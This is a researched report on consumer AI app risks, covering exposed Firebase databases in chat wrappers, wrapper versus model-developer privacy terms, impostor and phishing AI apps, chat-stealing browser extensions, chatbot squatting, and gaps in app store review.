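A fix within hours is unusual. MrBruh's emails about open databases reached 8,270 addresses, and a month later the owners had closed 228 databases. Quittr, an app for people trying to quit pornography, had the same type of Firebase fault. Its founder promised to fix it within hours, but months later the researcher who had warned him found it still unfixed, according to 404 Media's *Multiple hackers warned anti porn app Quittr about security issue for months*.

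The speed of Codeway's repair does not show how long the database had been open before Harry wrote. It is unclear whether anyone else copied the conversations, or whether Codeway has records that would show this. Other people do look for such databases. SC Media's *Users personal data leaked by popular AI photo apps* describes three apps for identifying insects, spiders and dog breeds whose Firebase data attackers had already obtained.

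Firehound's publicity may have added to the risk by making the exposed data easier to find. The registry withheld the conversations and vetted requests for sensitive data, but it named the app and displayed the structure of the app's database. When TechRadar reported on the registry, it described the data as still accessible to anyone who knew where to look.

Codeway was named again in February, after Cybernews researchers found an unprotected Google Cloud storage bucket belonging to Video AI Art Generator & Maker, an Android app with more than 500,000 downloads. PetaPixel's *AI Image App Leaks 1.5 Million User-Generated Photos* (2026) reports that the bucket held over 385,000 user videos as well as the 1.5 million photos. The app's developers secured it after Cybernews contacted them. TechRadar's *Top Android AI photo and video editor* repeats the claim that Codeway made the app, but says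 TechRadar could not find it on Codeway's website or store page.

### How common the fault is

News reports gave two alarming figures for apps like this one, 196 of 198 and 103 of 200. The first is the share of apps listed on Firehound whose data was accessible. Firehound exists to list apps that leak, so this figure cannot be a rate for AI apps or for the App Store. The incident summary in the OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) reports that 196 of 198 "mostly AI-powered iOS apps" leaked data, but doesn't mention how the apps were selected.

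The second figure is closer to a rate, since Malwarebytes reports that Harry scanned 200 iOS apps and found the fault in 103. But the result depends on which apps he picked, and he may not have picked them at random. The PyPI page for the project's software, *Firehound Firebase Security Scanner*, shows that users can choose apps by searching the App Store for a phrase or by supplying a list. The program then extracts each app's Firebase settings and tests what it can reach, including after signing in anonymously or with an email address.

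MrBruh's scan gives the best estimate of how common this kind of exposure is, though only for Android apps. He and his friends took the 1.5 million most-downloaded apps on Google Play and found usable Firebase settings in 800,000. For each of these, their program tried to register a dummy account and requested the number of records in a collection called "users". It got an answer for 11,126 apps, or 1.4% of those with Firebase settings. The true share of apps at risk is probably higher, because the program checked only one collection name and no file storage, and because many of the 800,000 apps used Firebase only to gather usage statistics.

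Oude Reimer tested more of Firebase's services in about 1,200 popular Android apps and found around 150 services that anyone could access without signing in. Many held nothing sensitive, so he estimated that about 6% of the apps exposed sensitive data.

An older study by the security company Appthority found a large difference between platforms, which Cyware breaks down. Overall, 3,046 of the 28,500 apps that stored user data in Firebase left it open, according to Android Central's *Thousands of Android and iOS apps are leaking your data*.

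| Scan | Apps examined | Found open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firehound registry, January 2026 | 198 iOS apps on a list of leaking apps | 196 | Not a rate |
| Harry, reported February 2026 | 200 iOS apps, selection unclear | 103 | 52% |
| MrBruh, published January 2026 | 800,000 popular Android apps with Firebase settings | 11,126 | 1.4% |
| Oude Reimer, September 2025 | About 1,200 popular Android apps | About 150 services | About 6% of apps, by his estimate |
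| Appthority, Android | 27,227 apps storing data in Firebase | 2,446 | 9% |
| Appthority, iOS | 1,275 apps storing data in Firebase | 600 | 47% |

Appthority's iOS result makes Harry's 52% more believable for apps that keep user data in Firebase, but the figure is still not a rate for all iOS apps. None of these scans measured AI chat apps as a group. They suggest that a few in every hundred popular Android apps have the fault, and that the share is probably much higher among those that keep user data in Firebase.

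### Whose privacy promises apply

OpenAI and Anthropic each make one set of promises to people who use their own apps and another to companies that use their APIs.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lets ChatGPT users delete conversations and opt out of having their chats used for training. OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them, or has already separated them from the account for training. On the Free and Go plans, OpenAI may use personal data to personalise ads. The policy expressly excludes content that OpenAI processes for API customers.

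OpenAI does not train on data from those customers unless they opt in. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it. Approved customers can have their content left out of those logs.

Anthropic also has different retention rules for app users and API customers. When a user deletes a chat from the Claude app, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my data?* As of October 2025, Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic promises API customers that it will automatically delete their data within 30 days, with exceptions such as enforcing its usage policy.

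OpenAI does not train on API data by default, so in this respect people who use a wrapper get better terms from the model developer than people who use ChatGPT. But OpenAI makes that promise to the app maker, and it covers only OpenAI's copy of the data. The app maker's copy can outlast OpenAI's by years. Cybernews found that the video app had been storing uploads since its launch in June 2023. People who delete a chat in a wrapper depend on the app maker to erase it. If OpenAI had suspended Codeway, as it suspended FoloToy, the suspension would not have deleted the stored conversations.

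An app maker can negotiate stricter terms for the model developer's copy of users' conversations. Apple's *Intelligence in Xcode & Privacy* describes two ways to use ChatGPT in Xcode, Apple's programming software. Under Apple's terms, OpenAI must not train on requests, or store them unless the law requires it. If the programmer signs in with a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's own policies apply, and it may store requests and train on them.

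Wrappers vary in what they tell their users. JetBrains' *Data Collection and Use Policy* warns customers of its programming tools that prompts go to companies such as OpenAI, and that neither JetBrains nor the user controls what happens to them once sent. JetBrains also says it avoids AI developers that train on customer data. Codebuff's *Privacy* discloses that the company may analyse prompts and messages, including pasted content, to personalise ads.

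Disclosures can also be incomplete. According to 9to5Mac's *Security Bite*, the App Store disclosure for one popular assistant built on OpenAI's API listed messages and device IDs as the data collected, while its privacy policy also listed names, email addresses and usage data.

Apple requires apps that share personal data with third-party AI to tell their users. This disclosure would tell a Chat & Ask AI user about the copy held by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but the copy that leaked was held by Codeway.

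### An AI failure or poor security?

AppleInsider argues that the Firehound leaks are not a failure of AI itself, but the OECD's monitor logs them as an AI incident because the apps use AI and the leaks harmed users' privacy. AppleInsider is right about the cause, since the same mistake exposed an app for study groups and an insect identifier, and better model training could not have prevented it. heise online suspects that inexperienced developers used AI tools to write many of the leaking apps, but 9to5Mac cautions that nobody can tell that from the registry.

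Chat logs make an ordinary security mistake more harmful. Fox News notes that many people treat AI chats as private journals or therapists, and that the logs can reveal mental health struggles, illegal behaviour and relationships even without a name attached. A leaked conversation about suicide cannot be changed like a stolen password. The leak would have exposed that person's question even if the model had answered exactly as its developer intended. A kind and helpful answer may encourage someone to confide more, which makes the app maker's database more sensitive.

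Codeway could have limited the damage by keeping less data. An app maker could offer its users a 30-day limit on stored chats, like the model developers' own, though users would lose their older ones. A database left open for a day would then expose a month of someone's conversations instead of years.

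## Apps that pose as ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants

Unlike Codeway, which sold Chat & Ask AI under its own name, impostor apps, downloads and browser extensions use somebody else's name. Their users may get the genuine model at a high price, or a program that steals passwords.

| Behind the name | What the user expects | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| A working wrapper sold at a markup | The official app's age settings, parental controls and control over stored chats | The model's trained refusals, and the developer's monitoring of the app maker's account |
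| An app that barely works and earns from forgotten subscriptions | The same, with basic use free | Trained refusals, if a genuine model answers at all |
| A front for stealing logins | A business tool from OpenAI or Google that the store has checked | No assistant, so none of its safeguards |
| Malware | The official desktop program | Only the computer's own security software |
| A browser extension that copies chats | The assistant's privacy settings | The assistant's safeguards, if the user is on the real site, but a stranger also gets the conversation |

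### Overpriced wrappers and forgotten subscriptions

In 2023, when basic ChatGPT was already free on OpenAI's website, the security company Sophos examined early ChatGPT lookalikes. In *“FleeceGPT” mobile apps target AI-curious to rake in cash*, Chandraiah and Gallagher call them fleeceware, meaning apps that charge for something free elsewhere and push people into a short trial that turns into a costly subscription. Their revenue figures come from Sensor Tower, which tracks app sales.

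| App | Free use | Price | Revenue in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat GBT (Android) | Three questions | $10 a month or $30 a year | Under $5,000 |
| GAI Assistant (iPhone, same maker) | Three questions a day, later ten | $6 a week | Over $10,000 |
| AI Chat – Chatbot AI Assistant (iPhone) | Unlimited, between adverts | $8 a week | Unknown |
| Genie AI Chatbot (iPhone) | Four questions a day | $7 a week or $70 a year | Over $700,000 |
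| AI Smith (iPhone) | Five questions a day | Unknown | Unknown |

Genie earned far more than the others. It also worked better than most of them and used its own name, so it was closer to an expensive wrapper than to an impostor. Its weekly plan cost $364 a year, compared with $240 for OpenAI's paid plan. The $7 weekly fee would have bought about 87,000 words of answers at the API price Sophos quotes.

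The weaker apps gave people much less. Some Chat GBT customers saw only adverts, and one reported getting the same apology in reply to every message. AI Chat cut its answers off at about 1,000 characters, probably to save on API fees. Cutting answers off is a safety problem as well as poor value, because a model may put a warning or a helpline number at the end. Deleting one of these apps does not end the subscription, which the user has to cancel in the store's settings.

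Other impostors have no model behind them. Malwarebytes' *Attack of the clones* (2025) describes an imitation of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, that showed only adverts.

### Clones in Apple's charts

Makers of these apps often sell several nearly identical copies. In 2023 the security researcher Alex Kleber traced two developer accounts, Pixelsbay and ParallelWorld, to one address in Pakistan. The accounts' ChatGPT lookalikes shared 99% of their code, according to AppleInsider's *Scam ChatGPT apps are flooding the Mac App Store*.

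Two years later Kleber found an app called AI Chat Bot at number one in the Business category of the US Mac App Store. It imitated OpenAI's logo and design, and 9to5Mac found an almost identical app from the same developer. Apple removed AI Chat Bot on 1 November 2025. heise's *App Store* covers the same wave of clones and reports that one of them was back on sale after Apple had removed it. It cost €7 a week, €40 a year or €60 for a "lifetime" subscription. heise points out that even if the developer had paid for official API access, OpenAI could cut it off, leaving lifetime subscribers without the service they had paid for.

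The developer account Neural Techlabs kept returning under new names. Apple had already removed one of its apps, AI Chat Bot Ask Assistant, when TechRadar's *Watch out* reported in December 2025 that the account was selling another, AI Chat Bot for Google Gemini, with branding close to Google's. Several other accounts may belong to the same group. When Apple removes an app like these, the maker loses one listing and its ranking but can upload much the same app again.

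In September 2026, an app called Muse AI copied Muse, Meta's AI agent, which was then the most-downloaded iPhone app in the United States. *Not Muse in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the software developer Jeff Johnson, who had found the copy at number 20 on the Mac App Store. Its maker had reworded Meta's description line by line, changing the heading "Smart, but still learning" to "Powerful, but still learning". The copy was gone from the store by 29 September.

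None of these reports identifies the model behind the clone, so the clone may have lacked even the refusals trained into a genuine model.

### Fronts for stealing logins

In March 2026 the security company Trustwave reported on two iPhone apps, GeminiAI Advertising and Ads GPT, that used an assistant's name only to lure victims. According to VPNCentral's *Phishing campaign uses fake ChatGPT and Gemini iPhone apps*, the attackers sent business users emails offering an AI advertising tool and linking to a listing in Apple's App Store. Once installed, the app showed a Facebook login screen and sent the username and password to the attackers.

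VPNCentral could not find the listings itself, but the email security company Mimecast tracked a campaign using the same two app names. *AI Brand Impersonation Targets Meta Business Accounts Through Malicious Mobile Apps* (Clarke, Archa and Mendahun, 2026) reports more than 35,000 phishing emails in April alone. Many invited the recipient to "test" a new advertising product from Google Gemini or ChatGPT. The attackers targeted social media managers, whose Facebook logins can give access to a company's advertising accounts and payment methods. A thief with that access can run adverts at the company's expense or sell the account. Customers had used App Store reviews to warn of stolen data while the apps were still available.

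The same scheme works with brands outside AI. *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads* (Saleh, 2026) describes 19 apps, released within 12 days, that turned into a fake Meta Ads Manager after Apple had approved them as harmless tools. They opened Facebook's real login page inside the app and took the user's logged-in session. Two-factor authentication, which VPNCentral recommends, limits the damage from a stolen password but does much less once a thief has a logged-in session.

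### Malware under an assistant's name

On computers, attackers can skip the app stores and offer a fake download on the web. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews attacks on the company's customers from July 2025 to June 2026. Of 38 AI-related cases, 30 involved fake AI software, and attackers used Claude's name as the lure in 26. Sophos counted only cases that its analysts had linked to AI, so the figures show which names attackers preferred but not how often people encounter fake AI software.

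Typically, someone searches for an AI coding tool and clicks an advert or a manipulated search result. The page looks like a polished installation guide, but the command it gives visitors to paste into their computer installs malware. The security company Push Security, quoted in Hackread's *Fake ChatGPT Desktop App Ads Used to Push Password-Stealing Malware*, argues that AI tools have made this way of installing software normal for people who cannot tell a safe command from a harmful one. Attackers may use Claude's name so often because programmers install its coding tool with a command.

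Attackers also choose which product to imitate based on the news. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) reports that a fake installer for DeepSeek V4 appeared in April 2026, within hours of DeepSeek's preview of the model. The installer led to Vidar, a program that steals information from the victim's computer. Microsoft found the same malicious file under other names, including GPT-5.5, Claude Code and Kimi.

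The standard advice to check the web address does not always protect users, because some attackers have put their lures on the assistants' own websites. Claude users can publish "artifacts", small web pages made with the model, on claude.ai. These pages carry a notice that their content is "user-generated and unverified". In July 2026 one such page imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app and led to malware that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* reports that the campaign hit more than 29 organisations. An Azerbaijani government alert, *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected*, describes a similar trick on chatgpt.com, in which attackers posted a fake notice that the web version was down, with a button to download a desktop app.

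Anthropic had removed the malicious artifact by 22 July. It could delete the page because it was on Anthropic's own site, whereas a model developer cannot delete a listing in another company's store. Incidents involving the same outside download site still continued into August.

### Browser extensions that copy chats

A browser extension with permission to read every page can read a conversation on the real ChatGPT site and send a copy to the extension's operator, even if the user has the official model, an age-appropriate account and the strictest privacy settings.

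OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes the largest case. Two Chrome extensions, one with over 600,000 users and the other with over 300,000, offered a sidebar for chatting with well-known models. They copied the design of a legitimate sidebar made by the company AITOPIA. Users agreed to share "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", but every 30 minutes the extensions sent the operators their ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the address of every page they visited. Uninstalling one extension opened the store page for the other.

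OX Security reported the extensions to Google on 29 December 2025, and they were gone by late January, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026). The store's install counter doesn't measure how many people used them, but Microsoft detected activity in more than 20,000 organisations. Microsoft also found that updates switched data collection back on for people who had turned it off. In some cases, an AI-driven browser downloaded the extension without the user's explicit approval.

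In *AiFrame*, Kahllon links another 30 extensions, with over 260,000 users in total, to a single operation. They posed as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and 15 of them could read messages in Gmail. Each extension displayed a page from the operator's server as its interface, so the operator could change what the extension did without sending Google an update to review. Two weeks after one extension, Gemini AI Sidebar, was removed, an identical copy appeared under a new name and reached 50,000 installs. Another extension was called ChatGBT, nearly the same misspelling Sophos found on Google Play in 2023.

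Smaller cases follow the same pattern. Sophos reported that a fake Perplexity extension with 10,000 installs and a 4.7-star rating intercepted searches. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes a DeepSeek lookalike with about 350 installs. Its first two versions were harmless, and a later update added the harmful code.

### Imitation inside the custom chatbot stores

OpenAI's GPT Store and rivals such as Poe and FlowGPT list chatbots that people make by writing instructions for an existing model. In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024) looked for imitations among 785,129 chatbots in six of these stores.

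One study defined squatting as giving a chatbot the same name as an established one, or a slightly altered version of it. The study used a program that took the names of 1,000 top-ranked chatbots and produced variants by 14 rules, such as dropping punctuation ("DALL·E" to "DALLE"), adding a word ("DALL·E pro"), adding an emoji or changing the order of the words. The program then checked which variants existed.

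To find cloning, they compared the chatbots' public descriptions and the instructions that control their behaviour. After looking for exact copies, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one set of instructions into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

Pairs of instructions that scored at least 0.95 counted as near-copies, which means at most about 25 edits for instructions of 500 characters. This test would miss paraphrases, so the researchers also used BERT, a language model that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and flagged pairs with very similar lists.

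They found 3,509 squatting chatbots and 9,575 clones across the six stores. A shared name is weak evidence of imitation, though. In the data, 214 chatbots duplicated the name "Prompt Engineer" and 154 duplicated "Translator", which many people could think of independently. The 227 chatbots that closely matched another in name, description and instructions are stronger evidence.

The researchers then inspected a sample by hand and found that 18.7% of 347 squatting chatbots and 4.9% of 370 clones broke the stores' usage policies. Of the squatting chatbots, 16.4% steered users towards sexual, violent or illegal material. The paper's abstract mentions phishing and malware, but only one squatting chatbot (0.3%) linked to an unknown website. The paper gives no rate for ordinary chatbots, so there is no basis for concluding that imitators break the rules more often.

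In 2024, then, the main risk in these stores was bad content. Chatbots in the GPT Store run inside ChatGPT, so their users keep more of OpenAI's safeguards than people who install an impostor phone app. By autumn 2026, attackers were using a custom chatbot to lead people out of ChatGPT. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes one named "Plus 5.6", which sounds like an official OpenAI model. Whatever the user typed, it replied that ChatGPT was having problems and offered a "backup domain". The link led to a fake security check and a command that installed malware.

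Huntress, which discovered the chatbot, investigated at least 40 incidents linked to the fake security check but could confirm only two that began with the chatbot. OpenAI reportedly removed it on 25 September, and researchers found another chatbot from the same campaign two days later. A search that starts from the names of popular custom chatbots, as Xie and colleagues' did, could miss one that imitates the name of OpenAI's own model.

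### Why people install them

Slashdot's *The Mac App Flea Market* reports that a search for "AI chat" in the Mac App Store in September 2025 returned dozens of apps with icons almost identical to ChatGPT's. Most of their names combined "AI", "Chat" and "Bot" in some order, and one spelled "AI" with a lowercase L.

The real ChatGPT was not among the results, because OpenAI offers its Mac program only on its own website. Meta's Muse was also missing from the Mac App Store, so the copy had no competition there. According to heise, the first wave of iPhone clones subsided once OpenAI released an official app in May 2023. DeepSeek also had no official V4 page on GitHub, where programmers share code. Four days after the preview, Microsoft found the fake GitHub page ranked first on Bing for one obvious search, above DeepSeek's official page on another site. On Google, the fake and two copies of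 it took three of the top four places.

Listing official apps wherever people are likely to search for them would be an easy remedy, even if OpenAI would rather distribute its Mac program itself. It would not stop every impostor, since ChatGPT and Gemini both had official iPhone apps when the fake advertising tools appeared.

Advertising lets an impostor appear above the real product in search results. When Saleh searched Apple's store for "ads manager" on 30 November 2026, a two-week-old fake app appeared in the paid slot above Meta's own apps, and a different fake appeared there the next day. Some victims of "Plus 5.6" had clicked a sponsored Google result for "ChatGPT".

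Stores also display signs of approval that people reasonably take as evidence of safety. The larger of the two extensions OX Security reported carried Google's "Featured" badge, as did several on Kahllon's list. Apple tells customers that a member of its review team checks every app. Review stops some impostors, but customers can't tell from a listing how much the reviewer saw.

### What a legitimate wrapper may call itself

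Developers of honest wrappers have good reason to name the underlying model, since customers can hardly judge the product without knowing which model it uses. Trademark law in the United States and the EU generally allows a company to use another's brand name to describe its own product truthfully, as long as this doesn't lead customers to think the brand's owner made or endorsed it. On that principle, a developer may write "uses OpenAI's GPT-5" in an app's description if it is true, but may not give the app ChatGPT's name and icon.

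Private rules can be stricter. According to VPNCentral's summary, Apple's guidelines bar apps from using another developer's brand or product name without approval. TechRadar writes that mentioning ChatGPT in an app's description or metadata violates OpenAI's branding guidelines. Taken literally, that would stop a wrapper's developer from telling customers whose model they were paying for. But TechRadar was writing about a developer that also copied logos and interfaces, and its summary may be broader than the rule.

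Some apps are harder to judge because they use a real name in a misleading position. The title "AI Chat Bot for Google Gemini" might be accurate if Gemini answers the questions, but many people would take the app for a Google product. The clone that heise describes had a generic title and put "OpenAI", "ChatGPT" and "GPT-5" in the subtitle, where they would help it appear in searches. A wrapper's publisher can make the relationship clear by using its own brand in the title, naming the model in the description and stating that the model's developer does not run the app.

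OpenAI can enforce its brand rules against an API customer by closing the customer's account. If an impostor app uses another company's model, or no model at all, OpenAI has no account to close and must ask the app store to remove the app or go to court.

### How many impostors there are

Nobody has a reliable count of impostor AI apps in the phone app stores. Most of the evidence comes from individual discoveries, often by people who look for such apps in their spare time. Johnson calls scam hunting "merely an occasional hobby" and says he finds new cases whenever he looks.

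Johnson and an anonymous Reddit commenter draw opposite conclusions from the same few news stories. The commenter takes them as a sign that Apple catches most scams before the public sees them, while Johnson believes that most scams get through unnoticed. Tsai sides with Johnson because the publicised cases tend to be near the top of the charts. It is more likely that people notice the popular fakes than that every fake Apple missed became popular. This is a good reason to think the known cases are an undercount, but it doesn't show how large the undercount is.

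The security companies' figures don't provide a useful estimate. Sophos and Huntress see only attacks on their own customers, and counts of extension installs don't cover phone apps. A useful estimate would require a random sample of the apps that appear when people search for an assistant. Researchers would have to install each one and record who publishes it, what data it sends and, where possible, which model it uses.

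## What app store review catches and misses

Apple and Google both check apps before listing them. But a reviewer looks at an app once, and much of what an AI app does depends on servers that its maker can change the next day. Review is therefore much better at catching an app that already looks wrong when it is submitted than one that follows the rules during the check and changes afterwards.

### What a reviewer can see

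Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require a developer to submit a finished app, give the reviewer a working login, keep the app's servers running and explain any feature that isn't obvious. In-app purchases must be visible and working. These requirements should let a reviewer find crashes, a description that doesn't match the product, or a social app with no way to report abuse. Apple also scans each app for malware.

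On other points, Apple relies on what the developer tells it. The age rating, for example, comes from the developer's answers to a questionnaire. The guidelines also require "appropriate security measures" for users' data, but nobody could have noticed Codeway's open database by using Chat & Ask AI normally. An automated test could have found it, since Harry's scanner did.

Chatbots are hard to review because their behaviour depends on the conversation. A reviewer who asked a few questions would probably have missed Kumma's worst answers, which came in long sessions. A wrapper's maker can also swap the model or rewrite the system prompt on its own server without sending the store an update. A companion app could pass review with a mild persona and switch to a sexual one a week later without any change to the software on the phone.

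Honest developers routinely change their apps from a server. A shop updates its prices, and a bank may turn on a new feature for a tenth of its customers to test it. Programmers call such a switch a feature flag. The app checks with the server whether to show the feature, and the server can send different users different answers. A dishonest developer can use the same method to show the reviewer a harmless app and some customers another one. Epic Games made the trick famous in 2020, when it turned on its own payment system in Fortnite after Apple had approved the app.

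### Deepfake tools inside ordinary-looking apps

In November 2026, WIRED reported on more than 400 connected apps and web domains that used this kind of switch. Many looked like language tutors, workout coaches or pet-photo editors but hid tools for making sexual deepfakes of real people. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) describes one of them, Viefur, which charged about $4 for 130 digital coins to turn pet photos into portraits. Its hidden interface let customers upload a photo of a person, put that person into a sexual scene and pay for the result in a separate currency. Some scenes depicted sexual violence.

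Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined the apps' code. Once installed, each app contacted a server that determined whether the user would see the explicit version. Bouchaud found no clear list of criteria, but coming from one of the network's adverts on Facebook or Instagram seemed to be one trigger. Someone who opened the same app from its ordinary store page, as a parent might, would usually see only the pet portraits.

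The adverts therefore attracted customers and helped to sort them. They were explicit about what the apps did, so the network was easier to spot through its adverts than through its store listings. AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 adverts since January 2026 that matched the network's pattern, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*.

The headline figure of 400 is a cumulative count. The researchers followed clues in the adverts and in the settings of related websites and found records of 444 apps, which were never all on sale together. On 11 September, 27 were available on Google Play and 21 on the App Store. The operators had been publishing such apps for about a year, sometimes dozens a week, according to the WIRED passages in Tsai's *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026).

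Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it the domains involved. Apple said that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers later replaced the approved web content with pornography (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it, and did not comment. WIRED traced the apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited, which reportedly removed signs of its connection after reporters got in touch.

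Meta told WIRED that it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. It also said it had banned the operator in 2025. If AI Forensics matched the adverts correctly, the ban did not keep the operator off Meta's platforms for long.

Apple's account, that the apps complied when it reviewed them, is believable. iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it* reports that Apple gave a similar explanation in August for Kromix, an app promoted on Facebook with a deepfake of an American politician. If the apps did comply at review, a more careful reviewer would have approved them too. Catching them requires a check after approval, preferably one that reaches the app by the same route as its customers.

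A store could also look for related apps whenever it finds a bad one. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that small clusters of connected operators often run the websites behind nudify tools and share hosting and branding. AI Forensics linked hundreds of apps without access to the records Apple and Google hold, which include developers' account details and every version of the apps they submitted.

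### Apps that nobody had hidden

Concealment explains only part of the problem, because the stores also offered many "nudify" apps that anyone could find by searching. In early 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store that could undress women in photos (*Broken Promises*). Some only put women in bikinis or other minimal clothing. Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen apps after the group and CNBC contacted them.

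For *Dangerous by Design*, the group then tested the stores' search functions. Using new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone, it typed in seven terms, including "nudify", "undress" and "face swap". It recorded the stores' suggestions after each keystroke and tried the top ten apps for each term. Roughly 40% of the apps could show women nude or scantily clad. Some autocomplete suggestions led to more such apps, and 404 Media reports that an advert for one was the top result in three of the Apple searches. Google displayed a row of adverts for some of the most explicit apps.

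Feature flags can't excuse the stores' suggestions and adverts for "nudify" apps, because the stores write the suggestions and sell the adverts themselves. After press inquiries in April, Apple removed 15 of the apps and Google removed seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

### The rules now in force

Daring Fireball's *November Update to the App Store Review Guidelines* (2025) reproduces Apple's three-part rule on copycats, guideline 4.1. Developers may not pass off a slightly altered copy of another app as their own. They may not impersonate another app or service, and Apple can expel those who do from its developer programme. They also need permission to use another developer's icon, brand or product name in their own app's icon or name. Apple published this version in November 2025, soon after many clones of OpenAI's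 video app Sora 2 appeared in the store. 9to5Mac reports that Apple either removed those clones or made sure they reverted to their original names and icons.

The permission rule covers only the icon and the name, though some summaries suggest it is broader. An honest wrapper can still tell customers in its description which model it uses. Under Guideline 2.3.7, subtitles should not refer to other apps, and developers should not stuff their listings with trademarks to win searches. The clone that put "ChatGPT" in its subtitle broke that rule where any reviewer could see it.

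Guideline 5.1.2 requires an app to tell users clearly if it will share their personal data with third parties, including third-party AI, and to get their explicit permission first. A reviewer can check that the request appears on screen. Checking where the data goes is much harder, because a wrapper may send each message to its own server first, and the phone does not show whether that server passes it to OpenAI, a relay or somebody else.

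On 16 October 2026 Apple changed its App Store rules on intimate images and hidden features (Mendes 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). Guideline 1.2, which covers user-created content, now lists intimate images shared without consent among the problems apps must address. This includes images made with AI, and apps that fail to prevent and remove them risk being taken off the store (Rechsteiner 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). The practical duties quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核*) are the same as before: filter objectionable material, respond to reports, block abusive users and publish contact details.

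The new guideline 2.5.19 forbids "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features", and developers who conceal them in an app's code risk removal and the loss of their account. Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, notes that the rule is not really new. Its opening sentence was already in guideline 2.3.1 in April, which also provided for expulsion in serious or repeated cases. Apple's own announcement described the update as strengthening existing protections. The change makes the rule more prominent and names the bait-and-switch tactic, but gives reviewers no new way to detect it.

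Some of these rules apply only in Apple's own store. In the EU and Japan, developers can distribute iPhone apps through other marketplaces after a narrower Apple check called notarization. In the April version of the guidelines, that check included the rule on hidden features but not the ban on pornography or the requirement to moderate users' content. The October update also banned apps distributed this way from assisting human trafficking or child exploitation.

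Google Play has similar policies. Apps may not suggest an unauthorised connection with a company. Developers of generative AI apps are responsible for preventing prohibited output and must let users report offensive output within the app. Google also bans non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Developers must verify their identity, and organisations must supply a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier issued by a commercial data company. This makes it harder to open an account under an invented name, but one operator can still use several people's accounts.

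### The fake Meta Ads Managers

The fake Meta Ads Manager apps tested Apple's enforcement within weeks of the October changes. Saleh had reported the same scheme in July 2025, with app samples, recordings and network traffic captures. When he logged in to one of the apps with a test account that year, the account's advertising account and business portfolio disappeared within two to four hours, and posts promoting dangerous organisations appeared under his name.

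Saleh reported a weakness in Apple's review process as well as a list of bad apps. Apple removed the apps one at a time. In August 2025 its Product Security team closed his report because malicious apps were outside its scope, and told him that another team dealt with repeat offenders. That reason didn't address the weakness in the review process, although the division of work may be sensible, since security teams usually look for flaws in a company's own software.

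The 19 apps found in late 2026 shared one template. They passed review as products such as a collection of quotes, a ledger for shops and a map of audiences. A remote switch then changed them without an update for Apple to review. The method was already in use by 2022. Tsai's *Facebook Ads Manager Scam Removed From App Store* describes an app that stole Facebook advertising accounts that year after entering the store as a simple document manager.

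Some signs that the new apps were fake were visible. The first fake Saleh saw in the paid slot above Meta's own apps had an icon like Meta's, no ratings and a developer account in an individual's name. Tsai (2026), in *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store*, counts Apple's approval of such adverts as a separate failure from missing the switch. He is right to separate them, because Apple can require a human check before an unknown developer buys the top result for another company's product, and that check would not depend on finding hidden code.

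Saleh published his findings on 1 December 2026. He says Apple had removed all 19 apps by the following day. There is no public count of how many people had installed them.

Each of the 19 apps came from a different developer account, so banning one developer would have left the others on sale. Losing an account is much more serious for an honest company that has only one. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review, describes a developer of an AI photo app who lost their account over "manipulative or misleading behavior". He says Apple's letter did not identify an app, a date or a screenshot. He also says that a separate fraud team decided such cases when he worked there, but that App Review has issued some terminations itself since about the middle of 2026. Shoemaker is now an outside critic, and Apple may have had evidence it left out of the letter. Still, if Apple made specific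 accusations and had a second team decide these cases, it would protect honest app makers without helping anyone who can simply open another account.

### Talkie, which had nothing to hide

Talkie is a companion app where people chat with AI characters, often romantically. It is owned by MiniMax, a Chinese company that also trains AI models. The app had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026. In November, Apple removed it worldwide, citing sexual content. According to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026), Apple acted after ABC News in Australia and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked for comment on parents' accounts of finding sexual and abusive conversations between their children and the app's characters.

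The date of Talkie's removal is uncertain. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) gives it as 25 November. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) cites a tracking service that recorded the app disappearing from all 51 of its national storefronts on 17 and 18 November. Both could be partly right if Apple removed the app when reporters first called and confirmed the removal a week later.

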